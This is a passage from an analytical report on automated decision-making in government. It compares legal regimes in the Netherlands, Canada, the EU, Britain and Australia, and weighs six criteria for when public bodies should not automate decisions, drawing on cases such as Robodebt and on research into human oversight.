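Dutch public bodies used another system, SyRI, to pool data on people's work, benefits and taxes and flag some of them for investigation. They used it only in neighbourhoods with many low-income households, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*. SyRI did have its own law, but the District Court of The Hague struck that law down in February 2020, holding that it violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

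The court accepted that the state could use new technology against fraud, but held that the intrusion into privacy had to be proportionate to that aim. The government had kept the risk model secret, so the judges could not check how it worked or whether it was biased against poor people or immigrants.

This rule comes closer than the others here to making a state justify its choice to automate. Even with a law in place, the government has to show that the benefits outweigh the intrusion. The judgment could have stopped the childcare model, which also used a lot of personal data in ways that parents could not see. Smart Check might have survived, since the city disclosed how it worked. The same reasoning would have been less useful against Robodebt, where the main problem was false debts rather than excessive use of data.

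However, a court can strike down a law only after someone sues. SyRI's rules were more than five years old when the court struck them down, and parents could hardly challenge a childcare benefits model when they did not know it had selected them. A government can also propose a new law after losing in court. OpenGlobalRights describes a later proposal, which critics called "Super-SyRI", to let public bodies and private companies analyse even more data.

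### Scoring the impact in Canada

Canada's federal government requires its agencies to consider alternatives to automation. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, an internal policy from 2019, makes them complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The questionnaire covers why the agency wants to automate, whether it has considered options without automation, and what would happen if it did not use the system. The rest of the assessment works roughly as follows:

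1. Answers about the project, its data and the decision produce an impact score, as a percentage of the maximum.
2. Answers about safeguards, such as consultation and checks on data quality, produce a separate score.
3. If the safeguards score at least 80% of their maximum, the tool reduces the impact score by 15%.
4. The result puts the system on one of four levels. On the lower two, the system may decide alone. On the upper two, a person must make the final decision.

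A system with an impact score of 58% is on the third level. Good enough safeguards lower the score to below 50%, which moves the system to the second level, where no person has to make the decision. That is reasonable if the safeguards work, but the agency itself answers the questions about them.

No answer about alternatives automatically stops a project. A backlog is one of the listed reasons for automating, so Robodebt's designers could have ticked it. The directive's requirement to consult lawyers from the concept stage would have been more useful, because Human Services avoided asking its lawyers whether averaging was lawful. If Michigan's system had scored high enough, an official would have had to make each finding of fraud, but might still have followed the software's logic.

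### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It classifies many others as high-risk, including AI that public authorities use to assess whether people are entitled to essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Before using such a system, a public body must assess its effects on fundamental rights. The body has to describe who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what the body will do if something goes wrong, but it does not have to show that using AI is better than not using it.

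These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. Whichever date applies, the 2024 text gives public authorities until August 2030 to make many of their existing systems comply.

The Act would not have covered Robodebt or Michigan's system, because its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote, however much harm those rules do. The Dutch childcare model is more likely to have counted because it learned its weights from past cases, although such a simple statistical method is a borderline case. The language model that reviewed veterans' contracts was clearly AI, but sorting contracts is not on the high-risk list.

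### Britain's looser rules

Britain made it easier to automate decisions on 5 February 2026, when section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* took effect and replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the law had generally banned automated decisions, with narrow exceptions, and now allows more of them but relies on safeguards. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

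An organisation must now tell people how and why it reached an automated decision about them, let them respond, and give them a way to contest it. People can also ask for a human reviewer who, according to Hogan Lovells, must have the authority, competence and discretion to change the outcome. Such a reviewer might have helped Leah, the pupil in the example from England, who could appeal only on the grounds of mistakes in the data or process, but would have done little for someone who never saw their Robodebt letter.

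These safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. In 2020 Ofqual maintained that its grading model did not make automated decisions, because teachers and exam board staff took part. The British data protection regulator found that many employers also described their recruitment software as supporting decisions when it was often making them, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

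Summers argues in *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform* that the change weakens protection, but he does not want the old Article 22 back. He thinks a yes-or-no rule on human involvement becomes less suitable as governments automate more of their work. Lord Clement-Jones, a member of the UK House of Lords, proposed the *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill* to require public authorities to assess the impact of their systems.

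### Australia since the Royal Commission

In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made two recommendations about automation. It recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated government services, with a path to review, plain-language explanations and algorithms open to independent experts. It also recommended considering whether to give a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Ombudsman later cited the first recommendation in the aged care case.

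Neither would require an agency to justify its decision to automate. Experts with access to Robodebt's rules would soon have spotted the averaging, but they would have found the error in the jobseeker software only if they had also compared it with the amended law.

The government accepted both recommendations later that year, but this committed it only to considering them, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. It consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025, and in August 2025 it published a summary of the responses, the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 it put the Attorney-General in charge of work on a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

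iTnews reports that the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) checked the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, and published the results in January 2026. Only four agencies disclosed that they automated decisions, and none published a policy on how they did so. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must explain how organisations use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* notes that this requirement can apply even if a person makes the final decision. The OAIC published guidance in September, in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). The disclosure duty would have covered something like the Dutch risk model, but an agency can comply with the duty and still use a bad formula.

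### A new law for disability support

Parliament has also expanded automation before creating the general framework. On 19 August 2026 it passed changes to the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disability (NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026)). The changes allow computers to make decisions that involve discretion or judgement. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) sets out the process:

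1. The chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme authorises the program in writing and cannot delegate this task.
2. For decisions that involve judgement, the chief executive publishes fixed rules, under which certain circumstances always lead to a yes and others always to a no.
3. The chief executive must be satisfied that a program can identify those circumstances objectively, and that the rules match how the chief executive would decide.
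4. Cases that do not fit the rules go to an official.
5. The chief executive can replace a result that is not "correct or preferable".

One suggested use is approving cheap equipment from an agreed list. In the third step, the agency must justify its view that rules can capture the judgement, but it need not consider whether more staff would do the job better. The new law also permits the kind of fixed criteria that the Commonwealth Ombudsman had warned could fetter discretion.

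Robodebt might not have passed, because the chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the program does only what an official could lawfully do, which may include getting legal advice on the business rules. But if a program has authority to cancel payments and parliament later changes "must" to "may", someone still has to notice the change. In a system like the aged care tool, the chief executive could raise Bill's level only after learning that his case was unusual.

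Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, wrote that they knew of no precedent in Australian law for expressly automating discretion. They wanted computers to exercise discretion only where this clearly benefited the person affected. By 2024, parliament had passed 46 provisions letting computers make decisions, many with no safeguards.

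Santow and Sacher also argued, in an article for UTS (2026), that automated decisions would not get the usual internal review by a more senior officer. The department's August memorandum contradicts this, saying that the computer's decision is treated as the chief executive's own and that existing rights of review will continue.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) lists some concessions the government made in July. The agency must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, a minimum that leaves little time to stop them. An independent review will follow in 2029.

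On 7 September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill to carry out both of the Royal Commission's recommendations. She told parliament that the government had implemented neither, according to The Medical Republic. Her bill would require human oversight and an override for high-risk decisions. It would also prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions, according to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). That would bring Australia closer to the German rule. However, the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was developing its own safeguards, according to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), an article on Chaney's website.

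## Which criteria for withholding a decision from AI the cases support

The seven cases suggest six criteria for withholding a decision from AI. A good criterion would have ruled out the systems that did harm but not the ones that worked. It should also still apply if the model became more accurate, because otherwise it is only a reason to improve the model. The table ranks the six criteria by these two tests. The order is a judgement, since most of the cases are failures and some of the criteria overlap.

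| Rank | Withhold the decision when | Main support | Main case against | Would a more accurate model remove the objection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The rule would be unlawful if a person applied it | Robodebt, Michigan, jobseeker penalties | Wage apportionment, where people did the same without AI | No |
| 2 | The person must disprove an inference from group or averaged data | Robodebt, Michigan | Income averaging before Robodebt | No, though better records might |
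| 3 | Errors would outrun the capacity to correct them | Robodebt, Michigan | Sweden's automated decisions | Partly |
| 4 | The law or the task calls for discretion | Jobseeker penalties, England's grades | Uneven aged care assessments by people | Partly |
| 5 | Nobody independent can stop it | Robodebt | Amsterdam, where an insider stopped it | No |
| 6 | The case for automating rests on savings alone | Robodebt, in part | Sweden's cheaper parental benefit | Often |

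### Rules that nobody may apply

Before it buys any software, an agency can test whether a program's rule is lawful by writing it as an instruction to a clerk and asking a lawyer whether the clerk may follow it. In Michigan, the instruction would have been to record that claimants had lied if they did not return a questionnaire in time. A lawyer would have had good reason to object, because state law required proof of intent whether a clerk or a program made the finding.

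Robodebt would have failed the same test. David Mason came close to applying it in 2014, when he wrote that he could not see how anyone would defend the debts in court. The jobseeker cancellations would also have failed, because stopping a payment without considering whether this was the right response would have been unlawful even if an official had done it by hand.

A more accurate program would only apply an unlawful rule more reliably. Lawfulness ranks first among the criteria because nothing in the cases justifies ignoring it. But it has little to do with AI in particular. Australian officials apportioned wages unlawfully for decades, and they should not have done so with or without a computer. The criterion also doesn't rule out automating harsh but lawful rules, such as the Dutch demand that parents repay a whole year's benefit over a small shortfall.

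### Inferences that people have to disprove

Two workers with the same annual pay may have earned it in different fortnights. Robodebt applied the average to both and left each to prove it wrong. Michigan's agency treated averaged wages and unanswered questionnaires in much the same way. This criterion ranks so high because it would have ruled out Robodebt even if parliament had made averaging lawful.

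The harm comes from combining a guess about someone with a duty to refute it. Neither is always wrong on its own. Australian officials had averaged incomes for 30 years with few complaints, because they first asked the worker and the employer for the real figures. Governments also use group data without accusing anyone. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes how the United States gave older people early priority for scarce Covid-19 vaccines because age strongly predicted the risk of death, a policy that gave a healthy 80-year-old nothing to disprove.

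A more accurate model could not have fixed Robodebt, because a worker's annual income total was the same whether or not they had reported honestly. Fortnightly payslips could have shown the difference, and an agency that can get them from an employer has little excuse for making the worker find them.

Predictions about the future are even harder to refute. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that licenses teenagers to drive based on their predicted risk of an accident. A girl the state turns down cannot show that she would have driven safely, just as Leah, the pupil in the English example, could not show that she would have earned an A*.

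Wang and colleagues object to what they call predictive optimization, in which machine learning predicts a person's future and the prediction determines a decision about that person. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and examined eight applications closely, including tools that predict reoffending, child abuse and job performance. They found at least partial evidence of the same seven shortcomings in all eight, and argue that technical repairs cannot remove them. They therefore want to move the burden of proof to developers and agencies, so that an agency would have to answer each objection before using such a system.

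Of the seven cases, only England's grading model comes close to their definition. Robodebt and Michigan's system applied rules that people had written, while the Dutch model and Smart Check learned from officials' past decisions. Most of the shortcomings appear in the cases anyway.

| Shortcoming | Example from the cases |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | The Dutch office found parents who had made mistakes, then took away their whole benefit |
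| The model predicts something other than what matters | Smart Check learned which applications investigators had labelled "investigation worthy" |
| The training data do not match the people the model is used on | Over half of Smart Check's training cases had that label, but caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applicants |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Some English pupils would have done far better than their school's record suggested |
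| Errors fall unequally on different groups | Smart Check's bias moved from one group to another |
| A real chance to contest decisions uses up the savings | Michigan had a backlog of more than 26,000 appeals |
| People change their behaviour to suit the model | No clear example |

The best evidence against a general presumption is Grimon and Mills's randomised trial of a child protection score, which seems to have protected children without requiring any family to disprove it. One of the eight applications that Wang and colleagues criticised was a similar tool, but the two findings are compatible because a randomised trial is the kind of evidence that could meet the burden of proof.

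When Wang and colleagues published their paper in 2024, they softened the main claim in its abstract from calling predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate" to saying that it fails "on its own terms".

### Errors and the capacity to correct them

Appeals correct some wrong decisions, but only if the people affected appeal and win. A simple formula gives the number that remain:

Uncorrected errors = decisions × error rate × (1 − share appealing × share of appeals succeeding)

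Suppose that 20% of the people who receive a wrong decision appeal, and 80% of their appeals succeed. Appeals then correct 16% of the errors (0.2 × 0.8) and leave 84% uncorrected.

| Decisions | Error rate | Wrong decisions | Corrected on appeal | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10% | 2,000 | 320 | 1,680 |
| 800,000 | 10% | 80,000 | 12,800 | 67,200 |
| 800,000 | 5% | 40,000 | 6,400 | 33,600 |

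The figures are invented, but Robodebt's designers wanted roughly this increase, from the number of reviews their staff could do by hand to the whole backlog. Halving the error rate still leaves 20 times as many uncorrected errors as the small manual system did. To get back to 1,680 such errors, the agency would have to cut the error rate to 0.25%.

The formula is also too optimistic, because it holds only if the tribunal's capacity grows with the caseload. If the tribunal can decide only 4,000 of these appeals a year, it will correct 3,200 decisions in the first year and leave 76,800 people with wrong decisions. Halving the error rate would reduce that number to 36,800.

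A large number of errors does not by itself show that an agency should have decided fewer cases. In the second row, 720,000 people got the right decision, and many of them might otherwise have waited for years. Such delays matter a lot when an agency is paying benefits but less when it is demanding money, since few people suffer from waiting for a debt notice. A strict limit on volume might also have blocked Sweden's automated decisions, which people seem to benefit from, although nobody knows how many errors went uncorrected.

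Software errors can also be cheaper to correct than human ones. The legal scholar Citron (2008) points out that once experts have repaired a program, every later case benefits at almost no cost. American courts decide how much process someone is due by weighing that person's interest, the risk of error and the burden on the government. Citron argues that they should also count all the future cases. Paying an expert to examine the code for one child's health insurance can be justified if the expert finds a fault that affects thousands of children.

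For this to work, the agency has to treat a successful appeal as information about the rule. Human Services missed a chance to learn about its rule in 2016, when it settled a Robodebt appeal that might have tested income averaging. Agencies may also look for only one kind of error. Citron expects that officials would study the software if a terrorist got onto a plane, but probably not if it wrongly identified a four-year-old as a terrorist. The corrections to the veterans' contracts tool also addressed mainly one kind of error.

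### Discretion

Citron bases her test for automation on an old debate about rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 miles an hour, fixes the result in advance, while a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, requires someone to judge the circumstances afterwards. Rules are predictable, inexpensive to administer and the same for everyone, but standards can fit the unusual case. She would automate decisions where consistency matters more than discretion, or where human bias is a greater danger than people's tendency to defer to computers. She would not automate decisions in which people may plead circumstances that the software cannot anticipate.

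The cancelled jobseeker payments support her view, but they were also unlawful, so the top-ranked criterion already covers them. The discretion criterion adds something only where a task needs judgement that the law does not require. England's grades are the best example. Leah is invented, but staff at Cambridge Assessment had found real pupils like her before results day. For aged care, nobody has shown how many people are like Bill, whose decline the questions did not detect.

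A government can also remove discretion from the law, as Australia did when its aged care rules fixed the criteria for each level. Citron warned that automation would give rules an advantage because they were cheaper and more convenient, whatever results they produced. An agency that checks only whether the statute contains the word "may" will not notice that discretion has been removed.

Human discretion also has considerable drawbacks. Aged care assessors were inconsistent under the old system, and Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased. Discretion helps Bill only if his assessor uses it well, and another assessor might use it to favour whoever complains loudest.

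Technology has also weakened part of Citron's argument. She assumed that software fixes the outcome for each set of facts in advance, as it did in Robodebt and Michigan. A language model can read an assessor's notes and respond to factors nobody specified beforehand, so it might well detect how fast Bill is getting worse. But it would be harder to say on whose authority it weighed his decline against the needs of everyone else waiting for care.

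Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, combines the need for discretion with the quality of the algorithm.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people decide | Only people decide |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide |

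He calls an algorithm trustworthy if it has passed open and rigorous tests for the task, with stricter tests for higher stakes. In the top left and bottom right cells, people may use an algorithm to the extent that good research shows it helps them. A more accurate algorithm therefore gets a larger role, but it still does not make the decisions that most need judgement.

### Does a human check help?

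Many governments try to avoid the choice by automating a decision and having a person check the result. Green found 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents, that rely on some form of this approach. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some let officials depart from a machine's advice, and some require "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

Most of the research he reviewed suggests that people are bad at spotting an algorithm's mistakes. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often departed from risk scores, but typically to detain people whom the tool would have released, and they tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explaining an algorithm's output can lead people to trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces this deference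 but does not eliminate it. The arrangement is awkward because an agency adopts an algorithm that predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to spot the algorithm's mistakes.

Green also objects that the promise of a human check makes it easier to approve a bad system and moves the blame from the leaders who chose the system to the people who operate it. This objection would hold even if the checks worked fairly well.

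*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their old habits, and dermatologists who became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. It proposes two conditions for human control. The system must respond to the person's reasons, and someone who understood the system and could influence it must be answerable for what it does. Australia's aged care system fails the first condition, because what delegates know about a client can change the level only if it fits one of the questions. A department head who is legally treated as having made a computer's decision will often fail the second.

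The field experiment by Grimon and Mills (2025) is the best evidence against Green. Racial, ethnic, sex and income gaps in investigations were smaller among social workers who could see the algorithm's score than among those who could not. The researchers estimated that letting the algorithm decide alone would also have produced larger gaps than showing social workers the score. The comparison between the two groups of social workers is firmer evidence because the researchers observed it directly.

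These social workers had information about each case that the model lacked, whereas Michigan's staff often had only the records the software had already used. A human check probably works best when the reviewer has other information, time to consider it and the power to act on it. Green would accept such an arrangement if the agency had tested it. He mentions one promising design, in which officials make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice.

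Even a good test needs a correct answer to compare the official's decision with. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that for some tasks nobody can say what the correct answer is. If a hiring tool's supplier and the employer have different ideas of fairness, it is unclear which one the overseer should enforce. It is then very hard to prove that an overseer deferred too much to the tool, and according to the paper, expert testimony is the only workable method for now.

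### An independent power to stop

The cases give mixed support to a rule against automating decisions that no independent person or body can stop. Robodebt seems to support it, but insiders stopped the systems in Michigan, England and Amsterdam, and the independent court that struck down SyRI's law did so only years after the law took effect.

The cases better support a weaker criterion, that someone outside the project team should know the main objections and have the power to refuse. The Australian Cabinet committee that approved Robodebt had that power but did not know the objections. Amsterdam's alderman, who had not built the model, knew the objections and had the power to refuse.

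Some objections to an algorithm apply even if it is accurate. Critics of police facial recognition, for instance, argue that a system that worked perfectly would be better at watching people. Green concludes that agencies should have to justify in writing any use of an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, and wait for the public to review and approve it. In Amsterdam, this might have forced the city to answer the welfare recipients' advice. But democratic approval doesn't guarantee a good decision. The Dutch parliament passed the benefits law that ruined families, and Australia's elected government approved Robodebt.

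### Savings and the cost of delay

Hardly any agency automates only to save money. Robodebt's backers also spoke of fraud and integrity, Michigan's agency wanted better service, and Amsterdam hoped to keep people out of debt. If a rule forbade projects justified by savings alone, officials could satisfy it by adding a sentence about quality, and a more accurate model would give them grounds to do so. Saving money is also a good aim, and cheaper administration of parental benefit in Sweden left more money for other things.

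A more useful test is whether the savings depend on people not appealing. If automation saves $40 on each of the 800,000 decisions in the earlier example, it saves $32 million. With a 10% error rate, 80,000 decisions are wrong. If each appeal costs the agency $1,000 and 20% of those people appeal, the appeals cost $16 million, half the savings. The project then saves money only because most of the people it wrongs don't appeal. If all of them did, the appeals would cost $80 million and the agency would lose $48 million. Even with half as many errors, it would lose $8 million.

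Wang and colleagues write that a proper way to contest decisions undercuts the efficiency that developers promise. People need to see the data and the reasoning, and somebody has to read their objections.

Delay can also harm people. Cary Coglianese, who criticised the instructions for the veterans' contracts, and Alicia Lai give an example in The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022). In early 2022 the US tax authority estimated that it still had as many as 35 million returns from the previous year to process. An agency that refuses to automate until it has removed every objection may leave people waiting for money they are owed. But automation was not the only remedy, as the tax authority was trying to clear the backlog by hiring up to 10,000 people.

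### Human decisions as the benchmark

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, present the most thorough case against withholding decisions from AI. They argue that AI only has to be better than the people who would otherwise decide. Those people get tired, favour evidence for what they already believe and treat similar cases differently. For example, judges' sentences vary with the defendant's race, and the outcome of an American disability claim depends heavily on which official decides it. Coglianese and Lai cite an estimate that machine learning could reduce the number of people jailed before trial by up to 42% with no increase in crime.

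They apply the same legal test as Citron but reach almost the opposite conclusion. They think an automated system that makes fewer errors at lower cost would easily satisfy the courts, and that due process might one day even require the government to use it.

Some resistance to automation may also be a matter of taste. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) describes how people prefer human judgement even though algorithms generally do better. Solove and Matsumi (2024) reply that comparing algorithms with flawed humans overlooks what is lost when machines replace people. They also warn that combining human and machine judgement can draw attention away from the moral parts of a decision and towards the automated ones.

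It is fair to demand that AI be compared with the people who would otherwise make the decision, and this is an objection to any criterion based only on the machine's mistakes. Most of the agencies in these cases also failed to make this comparison properly. Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' bias, but Robodebt's designers had no comparable figures for their officers, and Michigan's agency never checked whether its staff's reluctance to find fraud was justified.

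Coglianese and Lai would avoid automation altogether unless it meets four preconditions, which is stricter than their argument first suggests. They wrote the preconditions for machine learning, but these also apply quite well to older software.

- The agency needs enough money, expertise and computing power to build and oversee the system. The veterans' department gave the work to an engineer in his first days there.
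- It must be able to state the goal precisely. Nobody had defined "mission critical" for the contracts.
- It needs the relevant data. Robodebt had annual totals for a fortnightly question.
- The data must fit the people the system will judge. Smart Check's training cases did not resemble ordinary applications.

So even Coglianese and Lai, leading advocates of automation, would have had grounds to reject some of these systems. They differ from Wang and colleagues mainly over what to do when the evidence is poor. Wang and colleagues would presume the system illegitimate, while Coglianese and Lai would compare it with the existing process case by case. For a decision that takes away someone's income or liberty, the presumption seems right, because the agency can test the system and the person affected cannot. For sorting letters or answering routine questions, the presumption would cause delay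 for little benefit.

### Asking before building

Most guides to responsible AI are written for agencies that have already decided to build a system, which is too late to help with any of these criteria. *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) lists 132 questions for an agency to discuss before it makes that decision. The researchers developed the list over eight months with 32 people from four American public agencies and three community groups, including managers, developers, frontline staff and advocates.

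Some of the questions could have changed the discussion in the seven cases. One is what evidence there is that the problem exists and that technology could solve it. Australian officials might then have had to explain how annual tax data could show that someone had misreported a fortnight's pay. Another is what new problems the agency might create if the tool did its job perfectly. For the Dutch model, the answer would have been that more families would lose their whole benefit.

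The guidebook does not change who has the power to decide. One participant said an agency's leaders had asked for an algorithm to help choose whom to investigate for fraud. The participant's team tried to "get them away from this", because the model would have wrongly flagged many people and investigations are highly intrusive. Like Mason in 2014, the team could explain the problem but not refuse the project. Kawakami and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions so that staff would not treat the guidebook as a form to fill in. An agency can therefore discuss all 132 questions and still build the system. When the guidebook came out, the agencies were planning pilots, so there was no evidence yet that it had led anyone to drop a bad idea.
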